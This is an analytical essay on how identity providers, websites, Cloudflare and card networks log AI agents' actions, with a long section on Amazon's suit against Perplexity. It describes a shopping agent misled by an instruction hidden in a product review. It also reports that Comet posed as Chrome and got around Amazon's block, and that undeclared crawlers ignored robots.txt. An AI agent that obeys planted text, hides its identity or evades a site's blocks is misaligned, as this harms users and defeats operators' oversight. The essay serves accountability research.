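Microsoft and Okta now sell products that record more than access. Microsoft's guidance on monitoring agents recommends logging what amounts to a full trace: the user's input, the system's response, the sources the agent consulted, and each tool call with its arguments, permissions and output. It also recommends that every record include an identifier for the conversation or run, so that the steps of one job can be linked.

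Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing a company's agents, is one way to collect records from them. A developer adds Microsoft's software kit to an agent, which then sends records in a common format to the company's administrators and to Microsoft's security and compliance tools. These records could be much more informative than the sign-in log, but their contents depend on what the developer has the agent report. They also have the weakness that *Notarized Agents* identifies, which is that the software being examined writes the evidence.

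Agent 365 covers only the customer's tenant, the directory in which Entra keeps one organisation's users, agents and permissions. If Dana's agent tries to book a meeting room at a hotel, Agent 365 can hold the agent's request and the hotel's reply, but it cannot show why the hotel's agent gave the room to someone else. The permissions that an agent identity inherits from its blueprint also apply only within the tenant.

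Okta's equivalent, Agent Gateway, keeps its log outside the agent. It sits between agents and the systems they use, enforces the customer's rules and logs each interaction as it happens, according to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*. An agent can't leave a step out of this log as long as its traffic passes through the gateway. But the customer decides which traffic does, and an agent running under Dana's own login may bypass the gateway entirely.

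### One tenant or many

Pico argues that an identity provider has records only of its own customers' agents. That is broadly true, but a large provider has many customers. Microsoft, for example, runs the service for all of its customers, while each customer can read its own tenant's log.

A software company can supply the same agent to many businesses, each of which has agent identities in its own tenant under one blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who adds a credential to the blueprint can reach every agent identity under it, in any tenant. The shared blueprint also suggests a way to join records. An agent's sign-in entry includes its parent application, so entries in different tenants should have a value in common. Microsoft could in principle use that value to compare how one supplier's agent signs in across hundreds of companies, if its contracts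 with them allow it.

Okta can also see agents at companies that don't use it for employee logins. In May 2026 it opened its agent product to customers of any identity provider (Okta, 2026). A business whose staff sign in through Entra, for example, can add Okta just for its agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The product probably covers a modest number of agents so far. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, said on an earnings call that the agent business was early and not yet material to the company's results (summarised in MarketBeat, *What Okta (OKTA) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

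Identity providers already use one customer's data to protect another. Okta's ThreatInsight analyses sign-in attempts across Okta's customers to find IP addresses that attackers use to guess or reuse passwords, and each customer can log or block traffic from those addresses. Similarly, Entra's log can list a malicious IP address or leaked credentials as reasons for a high risk level, and Microsoft would be unlikely to learn of a leaked password from the affected company's sign-ins alone.

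These systems suggest that some pooling is possible at this layer despite competition and confidentiality. A bank and a supermarket that both use Okta contribute to the same list without seeing each other's logs. But the list covers only addresses linked to attacks on logins. It doesn't record whether an agent followed its instructions after it signed in. Addresses are also a poor guide to individual agents, because many agents run in the same cloud data centres and may share an address with unrelated users.

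### Alerts between companies

The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets one company alert another when something changes about a user, a session or a device. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines many of the alerts, including those for a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets a company's security rules. An alert about a revoked session is a short signed message that identifies the user or session and the type of event. It can include the time and a brief reason.

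Suppose Dana's agent starts downloading the whole staff directory, and a security product detects it. The product could notify Okta, which could end the agent's session and, within seconds, alert the other services the agent uses to stop trusting that session. Those services would not receive the list of files or the instruction that prompted the download. The alert contains a conclusion about the agent's behaviour, and the evidence stays with the company that raised it. That is enough to stop the agent, but an insurer would learn almost nothing from the alert about how the agent had behaved over its last 100,000 transactions.

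The two companies must also recognise the same user or session, which is easiest when they serve the same customer. Dana's employer can connect its security product to its identity provider because it pays for both. A merchant that has no relationship with her employer would not receive an alert.

### The Blueprint Alliance

In September 2026 twelve companies agreed to develop this kind of sharing for agents. Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026) lists the founders as Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Databricks, Docker, Google Cloud, Lovable, Okta, Proofpoint, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Wiz and Zscaler. They commit to giving every agent its own identity, limiting its access to what its task requires, keeping delegation traceable and monitoring it as it runs. They are also testing connections based on open standards, including Shared Signals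 and CAEP, so that when one member's product detects a threat, the other members' products respond.

Several members compete, including Amazon and Google in cloud services and CrowdStrike and Zscaler in security software. Their willingness to exchange alerts is a partial counterexample to the third step of the argument for a neutral party, that competitors will not hand records to one another. It is only partial because the members announced that they would share threat signals and publish test results, but did not commit to exchanging agents' histories. The standards being tested include the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security logs that could carry much more detail if members chose to send it.

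The alliance mainly joins the products that one business uses. If Dana's employer buys from four members, their tools should be able to act together on a rogue agent. The next company to use the same agent would not benefit unless the members also began to share information across customers.

A second group, led by ServiceNow, has a similar aim but different members. The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and Stripe among the group's founders. Okta and ServiceNow want to advance standards for a kill switch that would revoke an agent's access on several platforms at once. Although OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals, have both joined, the scheme centres on a ServiceNow product through which each customer oversees its own agents.

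### Is an identity provider neutral?

Okta presents itself as the neutral company in this market. Sandeep Kumbhat, a technology executive at Okta, told SC Media that the company started the alliance because nobody else would and because it is "big on neutrality". Unlike Microsoft and Google, Okta does not sell a cloud platform or a leading model, so it has less to gain from steering a customer's agents towards a particular cloud or model.

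That makes it neutral between clouds and between models, but not between identity providers. Okta is the only identity specialist among the founders, and Microsoft, its biggest competitor, is absent. In the same interview Kumbhat said that Microsoft's apps were "not in the race" for serious uses of agents. Microsoft would have reason to hesitate before giving this company a record of how Microsoft customers' agents behave. Okta's gateway also competes with similar products from security companies.

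Microsoft has the greater conflict of interest. It sells an identity service, a cloud, office software and its own agents, and its sign-in log records which outside applications a customer uses and how often. A company whose agent competes with Microsoft's Copilot has to rely on contracts and competition law to prevent misuse of that information. The same breadth of business lets Microsoft trace a token from Entra into a mailbox. A provider that didn't sell email or cloud services would have fewer conflicts but would need other companies' logs to see as much.

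Neither company is a neutral party by the definition the argument uses. Businesses still trust both with their sign-in records, because the customer chooses the provider and the provider keeps each customer's log separate. Those terms would have to change before either company could publish an agent's record across organisations.

### When there is no common provider

An agent that shops on the open web deals with merchants that have no connection to its identity provider. Conventionally, either every service sets up a trust relationship with every other, or they all rely on one universal provider. Dmitri Zagidulin, who co-chairs the Decentralized Identity Foundation's working group on agents and is quoted in an article from the foundation, thinks neither solution can work worldwide. Connecting every pair of services quickly becomes unmanageable, because 500 merchants would need 124,750 separate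 links.

The foundation favours credentials that an agent carries and any merchant can check. One example, KYAPay, puts a verified identity, payment authority and limits on spending, time and merchants into a single token. Another, MCP-I, produces a signed receipt for every action an agent takes. These receipts would be behavioural data, but someone would still have to collect them from everywhere the agent had acted.

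*Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the company responsible for the agent. It is a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which supports a worldwide system of codes for identifying companies and other organisations, but it does not represent GLEIF's official position. GLEIF already has a digital version of the code that a computer can verify. The paper proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential that an agent could use to prove which organisation it belongs to and what that organisation has authorised it to do.

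A bank could then treat two agents from the same company as related, even if they had signed in through different identity providers. The agents would share the company code, which would remain in use after any one of them was gone. This matters because Griffin and colleagues expect agents to work in groups, often on small tasks and for short periods. They acknowledge that credentials may have to change at very short notice, which would be difficult if an outside body had to approve each one. They also ask who would pay for the checks. The code identifies an organisation, so it would suit a company's purchasing agent better than a shopper's. With a shopper's agent, a merchant could use the code only to find the business that runs the shopping service.

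The mandate itself concerns permission, so the credential would be just as valid after an agent's thousandth mistake as before its first.

### The shopper's sign-in

For the $118 shoe, the first relevant record would be the shopper's sign-in to the shopping service, which the service's identity provider would log with the time, device and location. If the service had registered its agent, there might also be a token showing that the agent could place orders on the shopper's behalf. If the agent checked out as a guest on the merchant's site, no identity provider would have an entry for the visit, and if it used the shopper's saved password, the merchant's log would show an ordinary customer.

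The price limit would probably not appear in any of these records. An ordinary scope might allow an agent to place orders, while the shopper's request for "a running shoe under $120" went to the model. A KYAPay token could include the spending limit, but the price of the wrong shoe was within that limit.

The log would still help rule out some explanations. A sign-in from the shopper's usual phone, with no risk warning, would make a stolen account unlikely. The log would not reveal the planted review, because the agent already had its token when it read the page. It would show an approved agent with valid access on the day of the mistake, as it would on the days of the 500 correct orders.

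## What websites record: signed agents and Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website records what an agent does there, whether or not the agent needed a token to get in. This record is more detailed than an identity provider's, but the site's operator often can't tell that the visitor was an agent. Some companies now sign their agents' requests so that sites can recognise them. Others have a commercial reason not to, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser, is largely about that choice.

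### What a site can see

A browser or an agent loads a page by sending a request to the site's server. The server can log:

- the IP address, which often indicates whether the visitor is on a home connection or in a cloud data centre;
- the headers, lines of text sent with the request, among them a User-Agent header that names the visitor's software;
- the page requested and the time;
- any cookie, a string of characters that the site gives a browser at login and the browser sends back with later requests, so that the site recognises the account.

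A website can sometimes identify an agent by its timing. Loading forty product pages in a minute suggests software, but an agent that works at a person's pace looks much like a person. The User-Agent header is weaker evidence because the visitor's software writes it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post by a former Mozilla employee, points out that even Chrome's header contains the names of rival browsers. Sites have long given unfamiliar browsers a worse page, so new browsers copy the old names. Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's header unchanged, and Brave often does something similar.

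None of this tells the site what the user asked for, what the agent read elsewhere or why it chose one product over another.

Many sites also use a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which receives each request first, answers it from a stored copy or passes it on, and blocks unwanted traffic. Cloudflare sees most of the information that reaches a site's server, and it sees this for every site that uses it, about a fifth of the web by its own count. It could notice one piece of software visiting a thousand shops in an hour. It would not normally know whether a customer later returned the goods, because the shop keeps that information in its own database.

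### Signing a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that gives sites a more reliable way to identify agents than the User-Agent header. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted it, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, took it up in 2025. The agent's operator signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

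1. The operator publishes its public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software composes a short text containing the name of the site, the time of signing and an expiry time, and signs the text with the private key.
3. The agent sends the signature in the request's headers, together with a list of what the signature covers and, usually, a pointer to the published key.
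4. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key, reconstructs the text from the request it received and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key recently signed a request to a particular site. An impostor can't produce one by copying a header, and a signature made for one shop fails at another. But the simplest signature covers the site's name and not the page requested or the contents of an order, though an operator may choose to sign more.

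Like an identity provider's token, a signature proves nothing about what the user asked for, or whether a hidden instruction has since taken over.

OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent in this way, and Visa's scheme for recognising shopping agents uses the same kind of signature. An operator's key is the same at every site, so it can serve as a shared identifier, but usually only for the operator. Two merchants could tell that ChatGPT's agent had visited both of them, but they could not tell whether it was acting for the same shopper unless the operator gave each agent its own key or added some other identifier.

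Signing works best for agents that run on the operator's servers. A private key included in every copy of a browser would not stay secret for long, so a browser like Comet would need a separate key for each installation or have to ask the operator's server to sign. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon, however, began over the User-Agent header, a much simpler matter than signing.

### What Amazon says Comet concealed

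According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed in November 2024. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent shopping in customers' accounts while Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical block. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

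Perplexity's choice of header mattered because of how Comet is built. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, divides the product into three parts. The browser runs on the user's computer and is the only part that contacts Amazon. The Assistant runs inside the browser and automates browsing. Perplexity's AI systems run on the company's servers and work out what the Assistant should do next.

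Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's IP address, with the customer's cookie. If the header also names Chrome, little apart from the pattern of clicks distinguishes the agent from its user. According to the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for navigating the site. Perplexity can therefore see why its software placed an order, which Amazon can't see from the requests it receives.

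### Whose permission an agent needs

Perplexity argues that a user who is allowed to shop on Amazon is also allowed to use software to do it. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes the company: "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user." On this view, Amazon has no more right to approve the agent than to approve the customer's browser. EFF adds that if a site could forbid any tool it disliked, it could also forbid password managers or screen readers for blind customers.

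Perplexity also says that Amazon is protecting its own business, and called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. This is plausible given that Amazon made roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Part of that comes from sellers who pay for a high place in search results, and an agent told to find the cheapest batteries can skip those listings. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. EFF notes that one of them, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, whereas Comet can compare prices across shops.

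Amazon gives reasons that don't depend on advertising. Kaba's letter cites published attacks in which hidden instructions turned Comet against its user, and Kaba argues that Amazon can't manage that risk without knowing which sessions belong to an agent. Kaba also complains that Comet doesn't offer customers the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

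The security concern is real, but it doesn't fully explain the lawsuit. Educated Guesswork notes that an attacker could hide an instruction in a product photo on Amazon itself, and that neither Amazon nor the browser has a reliable defence. A truthful header wouldn't stop such an attack, but it would let Amazon search its logs for agents that viewed the same photo and then bought the same unlikely item. According to the blog, prompt injection alone probably wouldn't lead Amazon to sue, since browsers have always had security flaws and Amazon doesn't usually sue their makers over them.

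Amazon's case for requiring agents to identify themselves seems strongest at checkout. An agent that spends money can cause returns, disputed charges and fraud that the shop has to deal with, while a screen reader changes how a page reaches one customer. The case is weaker for product pages that can be opened without an account.

### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorisation, so the courts had to consider whose authorisation counted and who was accessing the computer.

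In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco found that Perplexity probably broke the law because Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. PYMNTS says she relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, which had collected people's Facebook data with their consent. By that reasoning, Amazon's letter had ended any right of access Perplexity might claim through its users. EFF argued that she should have followed a later decision about public LinkedIn profiles, because most Amazon pages are public too. That argument applies better to browsing than to buying, which requires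 the customer's account.

The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March and threw it out on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the central finding that when a customer gives Comet a job on Amazon's site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The court also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

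Amazon's lawyer argued at the hearing that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity runs the model on its servers for commercial reasons and could put a smaller one on the user's computer. It also notes, in Amazon's favor, that the technology doesn't stop a browser's maker from sending the browser commands the user never requested. The resulting requests to Amazon would still come from the user's machine with the user's cookie, so Amazon's log would look the same as if the user had asked for them.

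The judges limited the decision to the facts before them and said they were not setting broader rules for agents, according to Retail Insight Network. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended claims but let Amazon proceed with those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case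 continues in the district court, and no court has finally decided whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

### The price of being recognised

Suppose a small company is deciding whether its shopping agent should sign its requests. Signing lets a shop keep an accurate record of the agent and investigate its mistakes, but it also lets the shop block every visit with a single rule. If the shop sells most of what the company's customers want, being blocked could ruin the company. An unidentified agent can keep working until someone detects it.

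This is close to what happened with Comet. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, says Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be allowed to use the store. Perplexity then declined to use a header that would have let Amazon "identify and block the Assistant". Perplexity could not use the header to identify the assistant without also letting Amazon block it.

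Websites can still block agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon detected Comet in 2025, and in September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which Amazon says does not identify itself either. Constantin reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the product. The August ruling concerned what a court could forbid Perplexity to do, and did not require Amazon to admit any agent. But detection costs money and produces mistakes, and Kaba says Amazon had to start again each time Perplexity changed Comet. When a website has to guess which customers are agents, its log is a poor basis for judging how any one agent behaves.

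Amazon could make it less risky for operators to identify their agents by promising to block agents only for security reasons. But in a statement about Muse that Constantin quotes, Amazon says outside applications should respect a business's decision "about whether or not to participate". A shop is entitled to want that choice, but it also gives operators that expect a refusal their best reason to stay hidden.

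Here, competition affects what gets recorded, whereas the argument for a neutral party assumes that the records already exist and that competitors won't hand them over. Even if Amazon gave a neutral party its complete log, many of Comet's visits might look like those of ordinary customers using Chrome. The neutral party would first have to persuade operators to identify their agents, which it could hardly do while shops remained free to use that identification to block them.

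### Is Cloudflare a neutral observer?

Cloudflare can see the same agents across many competing businesses, a view that AgentLair says nobody has. It can use what it learns at one shop to protect a rival without showing either shop the other's traffic, as Okta does with its list of attackers' addresses. Cloudflare can't see what agents do on sites that use other networks, and it sees requests but not the reasons for them. Still, it sees far more of an agent's activity than any one shop's log records.

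In August 2025 Cloudflare used this position to accuse Perplexity of hiding some of its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Some customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had told it not to. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had listed and used each site's robots.txt file, which holds instructions for automated visitors, to tell them all to stay away. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers included details of their content. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, the pages were fetched by other software, which identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list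 of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. It said most of those requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, and that its own use of BrowserBase accounted for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also objected to the word "crawler". A crawler collects pages in bulk before anyone asks for them, whereas Perplexity said its assistant fetched a page in response to a user's question. It made a similar argument for Comet a few months later.

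Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity's answers drew on visits that robots.txt had forbidden. The sites were new and unlisted, so the answers could hardly have come from anywhere else. The test doesn't show who sent the millions of other requests. Cloudflare attributed those with its own method of recognising software from traffic patterns, which outsiders could not check. The test also can't settle whether robots.txt should bind software that visits a page at a user's request. Cloudflare found that ChatGPT did stop when robots.txt disallowed access, so at least one competitor had accepted that rule.

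Cloudflare also had a financial interest in exposing software that hides its identity. A month earlier, it had started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and had introduced Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site set a price for each request. Cloudflare quotes the price to the crawler and collects the payment, and the crawler uses Web Bot Auth to show who is paying. Software that hides its identity avoids both the block and the charge. The accusation may still be correct, but Cloudflare made the observations behind it, wrote the rules for verified bots and sold the remedy.

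Cloudflare is fairly close to neutral between two shops, by the definition used in the argument for a neutral party. It doesn't compete with either shop, and it wants to keep both as paying customers. But it isn't neutral between shops and agents, because the shops pay it to control what agents can do. Perplexity would therefore be right to hesitate before giving Cloudflare a fuller record of its agents' behaviour.

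The maker of an agent's browser may see even more. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser sent it the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and had not opened the Assistant. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* says the data allegedly included identifiers that could link one person's browsing over time. No court has ruled on the claims, and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November. If the claims are accurate, Perplexity could follow a user and an agent across every shop they visited, whichever delivery network the shops used. The lawsuit also shows that users may sue a company they believe holds such a record.

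### The merchant's log of the shoe purchase

The merchant that sold the $118 shoe would have the best record of the trap. Its server log could show the visitor searching for running shoes, opening the page with the planted review and ordering a different item, with a time for each step. Its database would hold the review, the account that posted it and the date. The merchant might find more victims by searching the log for other visitors who opened that page and bought the same item.

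Whether the merchant knew that an agent had placed the order would depend on how the agent worked. An agent running on its operator's servers might have signed its requests, and the merchant would then know which company to contact. A browser agent on the shopper's laptop could have sent its requests from a home IP address, with Chrome named in the header. A two-second gap between the review and the order might raise suspicion, but many human shoppers also buy shoes quickly.

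If the merchant and many of the 500 earlier shops used Cloudflare, Cloudflare might have seen signed visits from the same operator at all of them. But since the operator would use one key for all its customers, Cloudflare could not easily tell which visits came from this shopper's agent. Neither Cloudflare's log nor the merchant's would include the request for a running shoe under $120, so a merchant looking only at its own records would see a customer who had read a review and bought a shoe.

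## What payment networks record

When an agent buys something by card, the payment messages describe the money in detail but contain almost nothing about the goods. Card companies are now adding ways to identify agents and record what shoppers asked agents to buy, and American Express has promised to pay for some of the agents' mistakes.

### From token to settlement

A payment token is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions. It is unrelated to the access tokens that identity providers issue. Visa's *Glossary* says Visa's token service follows the EMV specification, part of the family of standards that chip cards use. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens that only one authorised agent can use.

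A purchase with such a token has six steps:

1. The shopper adds a card to the agent's service, and the network issues a token for that card and that agent.
2. At checkout, the agent gives the merchant the token, usually with a one-time code that shows the token is genuine.
3. The merchant's payment processor adds the amount and the merchant's details, and sends a request for approval to the network through the merchant's bank.
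4. The network looks up the real card number, estimates the risk of fraud and forwards the request to the issuing bank.
5. The bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns by the same route.
6. The merchant's bank later submits the final amount, and the network works out what the banks owe each other. This last stage is settlement.

| Party | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The full order, the delivery address, the token and the bank's answer |
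| Merchant's processor and bank | The token, the one-time code, the amount, the time, and the merchant's identifier and type of business |
| Payment network | The same fields, plus the real card number behind the token and the company that requested the token |
| Issuing bank | The card number, the amount, the merchant's name, location and type of business, and usually some details of the token and a risk score |

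A four-digit code identifies the type of business, so the bank can see, for example, that the money went to a shoe shop. An ordinary consumer payment doesn't list the goods, although payments with business cards sometimes do. The network also gives each payment a reference number that stays with it through settlement and any dispute, so the banks can match their records of the payment without a new identifier.

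The network can recognise the agent only if the agent has its own token. If it pays with a card that the shopper saved on the merchant's site, the payment looks like any other online purchase. Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the shopper pays the AI company, which pays the merchant separately. Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" button worked this way. The shopper's bank has a record of a payment to Perplexity, and the merchant appears only in the second payment, which may not go over the same network.

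### What identifies the agent

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies signed requests, like those of Web Bot Auth, to shopping. Visa vets the companies behind the agents, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how merchants can tell the approved agents from other automated visitors. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an approved agent sends three kinds of information:

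- a statement that the agent is trusted and wants either product details or to make a purchase;
- data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant;
- optionally, payment data for the checkout.

Visa calls the first of these "agent intent", but it shows only whether the agent came to browse or to buy, not what the shopper asked for. The information goes to the merchant, or to the content delivery network that checks signatures for the merchant, so a visit that ends without a purchase may not appear in Visa's payment records.

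Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* reports that Mastercard planned to add Verifiable Intent, a standard for proving what a shopper authorised, to its Agent Pay product. Under the draft standard, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a shopper who won't be present for a purchase signs a set of limits that identifies the agent's key. The agent then signs each purchase with that key, so a merchant or network can check that the purchase came from the agent the shopper authorised.

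### What records the shopper's instruction

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent add signed records of the instruction, called mandates, which state what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the record into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that holds the shopper's card details, the merchant's payment processor and, where applicable, the network. If the shopper is present, they approve the final basket. If they will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase within those limits.

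AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the shopper approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and ordinary software checks the mandates. This prevents a hidden instruction that reaches the agent later from raising the spending limit.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* must include the merchant, the amount, the means of payment and a transaction identifier, but it has no field for the goods. The identifier is a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed. The checkout mandate contains the same hash, so anyone who obtains both mandates can show that they belong to the same purchase. A network that has only the payment mandate can't identify the goods by guessing, because AP2 requires a type of signature that makes the hash unpredictable.

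| Scheme | What identifies the agent | What records the instruction | Who receives that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature that matches Visa's registry | Only whether the agent wants to browse or buy | The merchant or its delivery network |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A key named in the shopper's signed limits | Limits on price, merchant and goods | The merchant gets the checkout part and the network gets the payment part |
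| AP2 | When the shopper is away, a key named in the open mandates | Limits on price, merchant and goods | The merchant gets the checkout mandate and the payment companies get the payment mandate |

Mastercard's design, still a draft in spring 2026, uses the same matching identifier as AP2. It also has a longer-lasting credential, valid for about a year, that links the shopper to a card. Mobile ID World says no single participant sees the whole record, but Legal Context Protocol, a separate project that describes itself as a complement to Mastercard's work, says issuing banks see the full transaction history. It is therefore unclear how much the issuing bank would receive.

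Both designs deliberately give two unrelated companies a shared identifier, which the other layers mostly lack. Creating it didn't require a neutral party. But AP2 doesn't specify how long each company must keep its mandate or how one company would request the other's. Its documentation describes an automatic way to fetch a checkout mandate by its identifier as very useful, but leaves it out of the current version. The identifier also covers only one purchase, so it can't connect an agent's orders to each other.

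### Why the wrong shoe passes

Suppose the shopper signs a mandate for "a running shoe under $120" and goes out, and the agent orders a pair for $118. AP2 states the final amount in cents, so the payment companies compare 11,800 with a limit of 12,000, and the check succeeds. The shopper had also allowed this merchant.

The words "running shoe" are harder to check. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* limits the goods to a list of product identifiers. The merchant's software confirms that the item in the basket is on the list, but it can't check whether the shoe suits the shopper. The agent drafts the list. If it includes every running shoe in the shop under $120, the wrong shoe is on it. If it includes only the agent's own choice, the planted review may already have affected that choice, and a shopper who doesn't know the models may well approve it. The merchant would find every signature valid in both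 cases.

A narrow mandate would stop the trick if the shopper had approved one particular shoe before the agent read the review. AP2's own example allows only one product, a limited-edition gold trainer in a women's size 9 that costs $199, and sets a limit of $200. An agent that put another shoe in the basket would fail the merchant's check. But a shopper who can name the exact shoe and size has left little for the agent to do. AP2 also lets a merchant ask the shopper to confirm an order if the request didn't name a specific product. That would give the shopper a chance to notice the mistake, though a merchant has little reason to interrupt a sale.

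Verifiable Intent has a similar limit. Software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, while the brand, colour and size are for information only. Mastercard acknowledges in *The race for intent, consent* that an agent's credentials can be valid even when its action doesn't match what the user wanted.

### How far a network can see

Card networks can see across shops and banks, so Pico's claim that they cannot see across organisations is wrong in those cases. More than 175 million merchant locations accept Visa cards, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*. Visa and Mastercard score payments for fraud as they happen, using patterns from across their networks. If a thief tries a stolen card at one shop in the morning, the network can raise the risk score at a different shop that afternoon without either shop sending its records to the other.

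A network could use agents' tokens in the same way, comparing how often banks decline one agent's payments, or how often shoppers dispute them, with the figures for other agents. An identity provider couldn't do this because it doesn't learn how purchases turned out.

Visa can see only payments made with Visa, so if half of an agent's customers pay with Visa and half with Mastercard, each network has half of its payment history. The networks also record only payments. An agent that searches forty shops and buys from one leaves a single entry, and an agent that leaks its user's home address without buying anything leaves none.

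The histories also contain little data so far. Mastercard reported in May 2026 that agents are involved in about 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, and 0.2% by value. It also described a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which 9% were open to an agent that buys on its own within limits they set.

### What merchants already send

Although Pico also predicts that merchants will not give Visa data on agents, merchants already send card networks and banks customer data when it helps them keep a payment. If a cardholder disputes a purchase, the issuing bank can take the money back from the merchant (a chargeback). The merchant can contest this with receipts, delivery records and messages from the customer.

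Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rules, introduced in 2023, let a merchant respond to a claim that someone else used the card by submitting two earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card. The merchant must show that details such as the customer's account, delivery address, IP address or device match the disputed order. This is a small-scale use of behavioural data to show who probably made a purchase. Visa also owns Verifi, and Mastercard owns Ethoca, services that let merchants send banks the details of an order before a complaint becomes a chargeback.

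Merchants often have reason to use these channels. Mastercard and Ethoca forecast that disputes will rise from nearly 261 million in 2025 to 324 million in 2028 (cited in Mușat, 2026, The Paypers).

Pico's prediction is therefore too broad, but it may still hold for the kind of data AgentLair wants. A merchant chooses which disputes to contest and sends a few records in the hope of keeping the money. It would gain much less from sending Visa a log of every agent that visited its site.

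The agent's operator has a less certain place in a dispute than the merchant. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, says that under Visa's rulebook the operator supplies the token and the context of the instruction but has no part in approving or settling the payment. The shopper is responsible for the agent's actions as if they had placed the order themselves. TinyFish adds that public documents don't explain what evidence an operator can contribute to a dispute file, or how much weight a bank should give it. The model provider's log may be the best evidence about the shoe, but there may be no established way to get it to the bank.

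### American Express and the cost of mistakes

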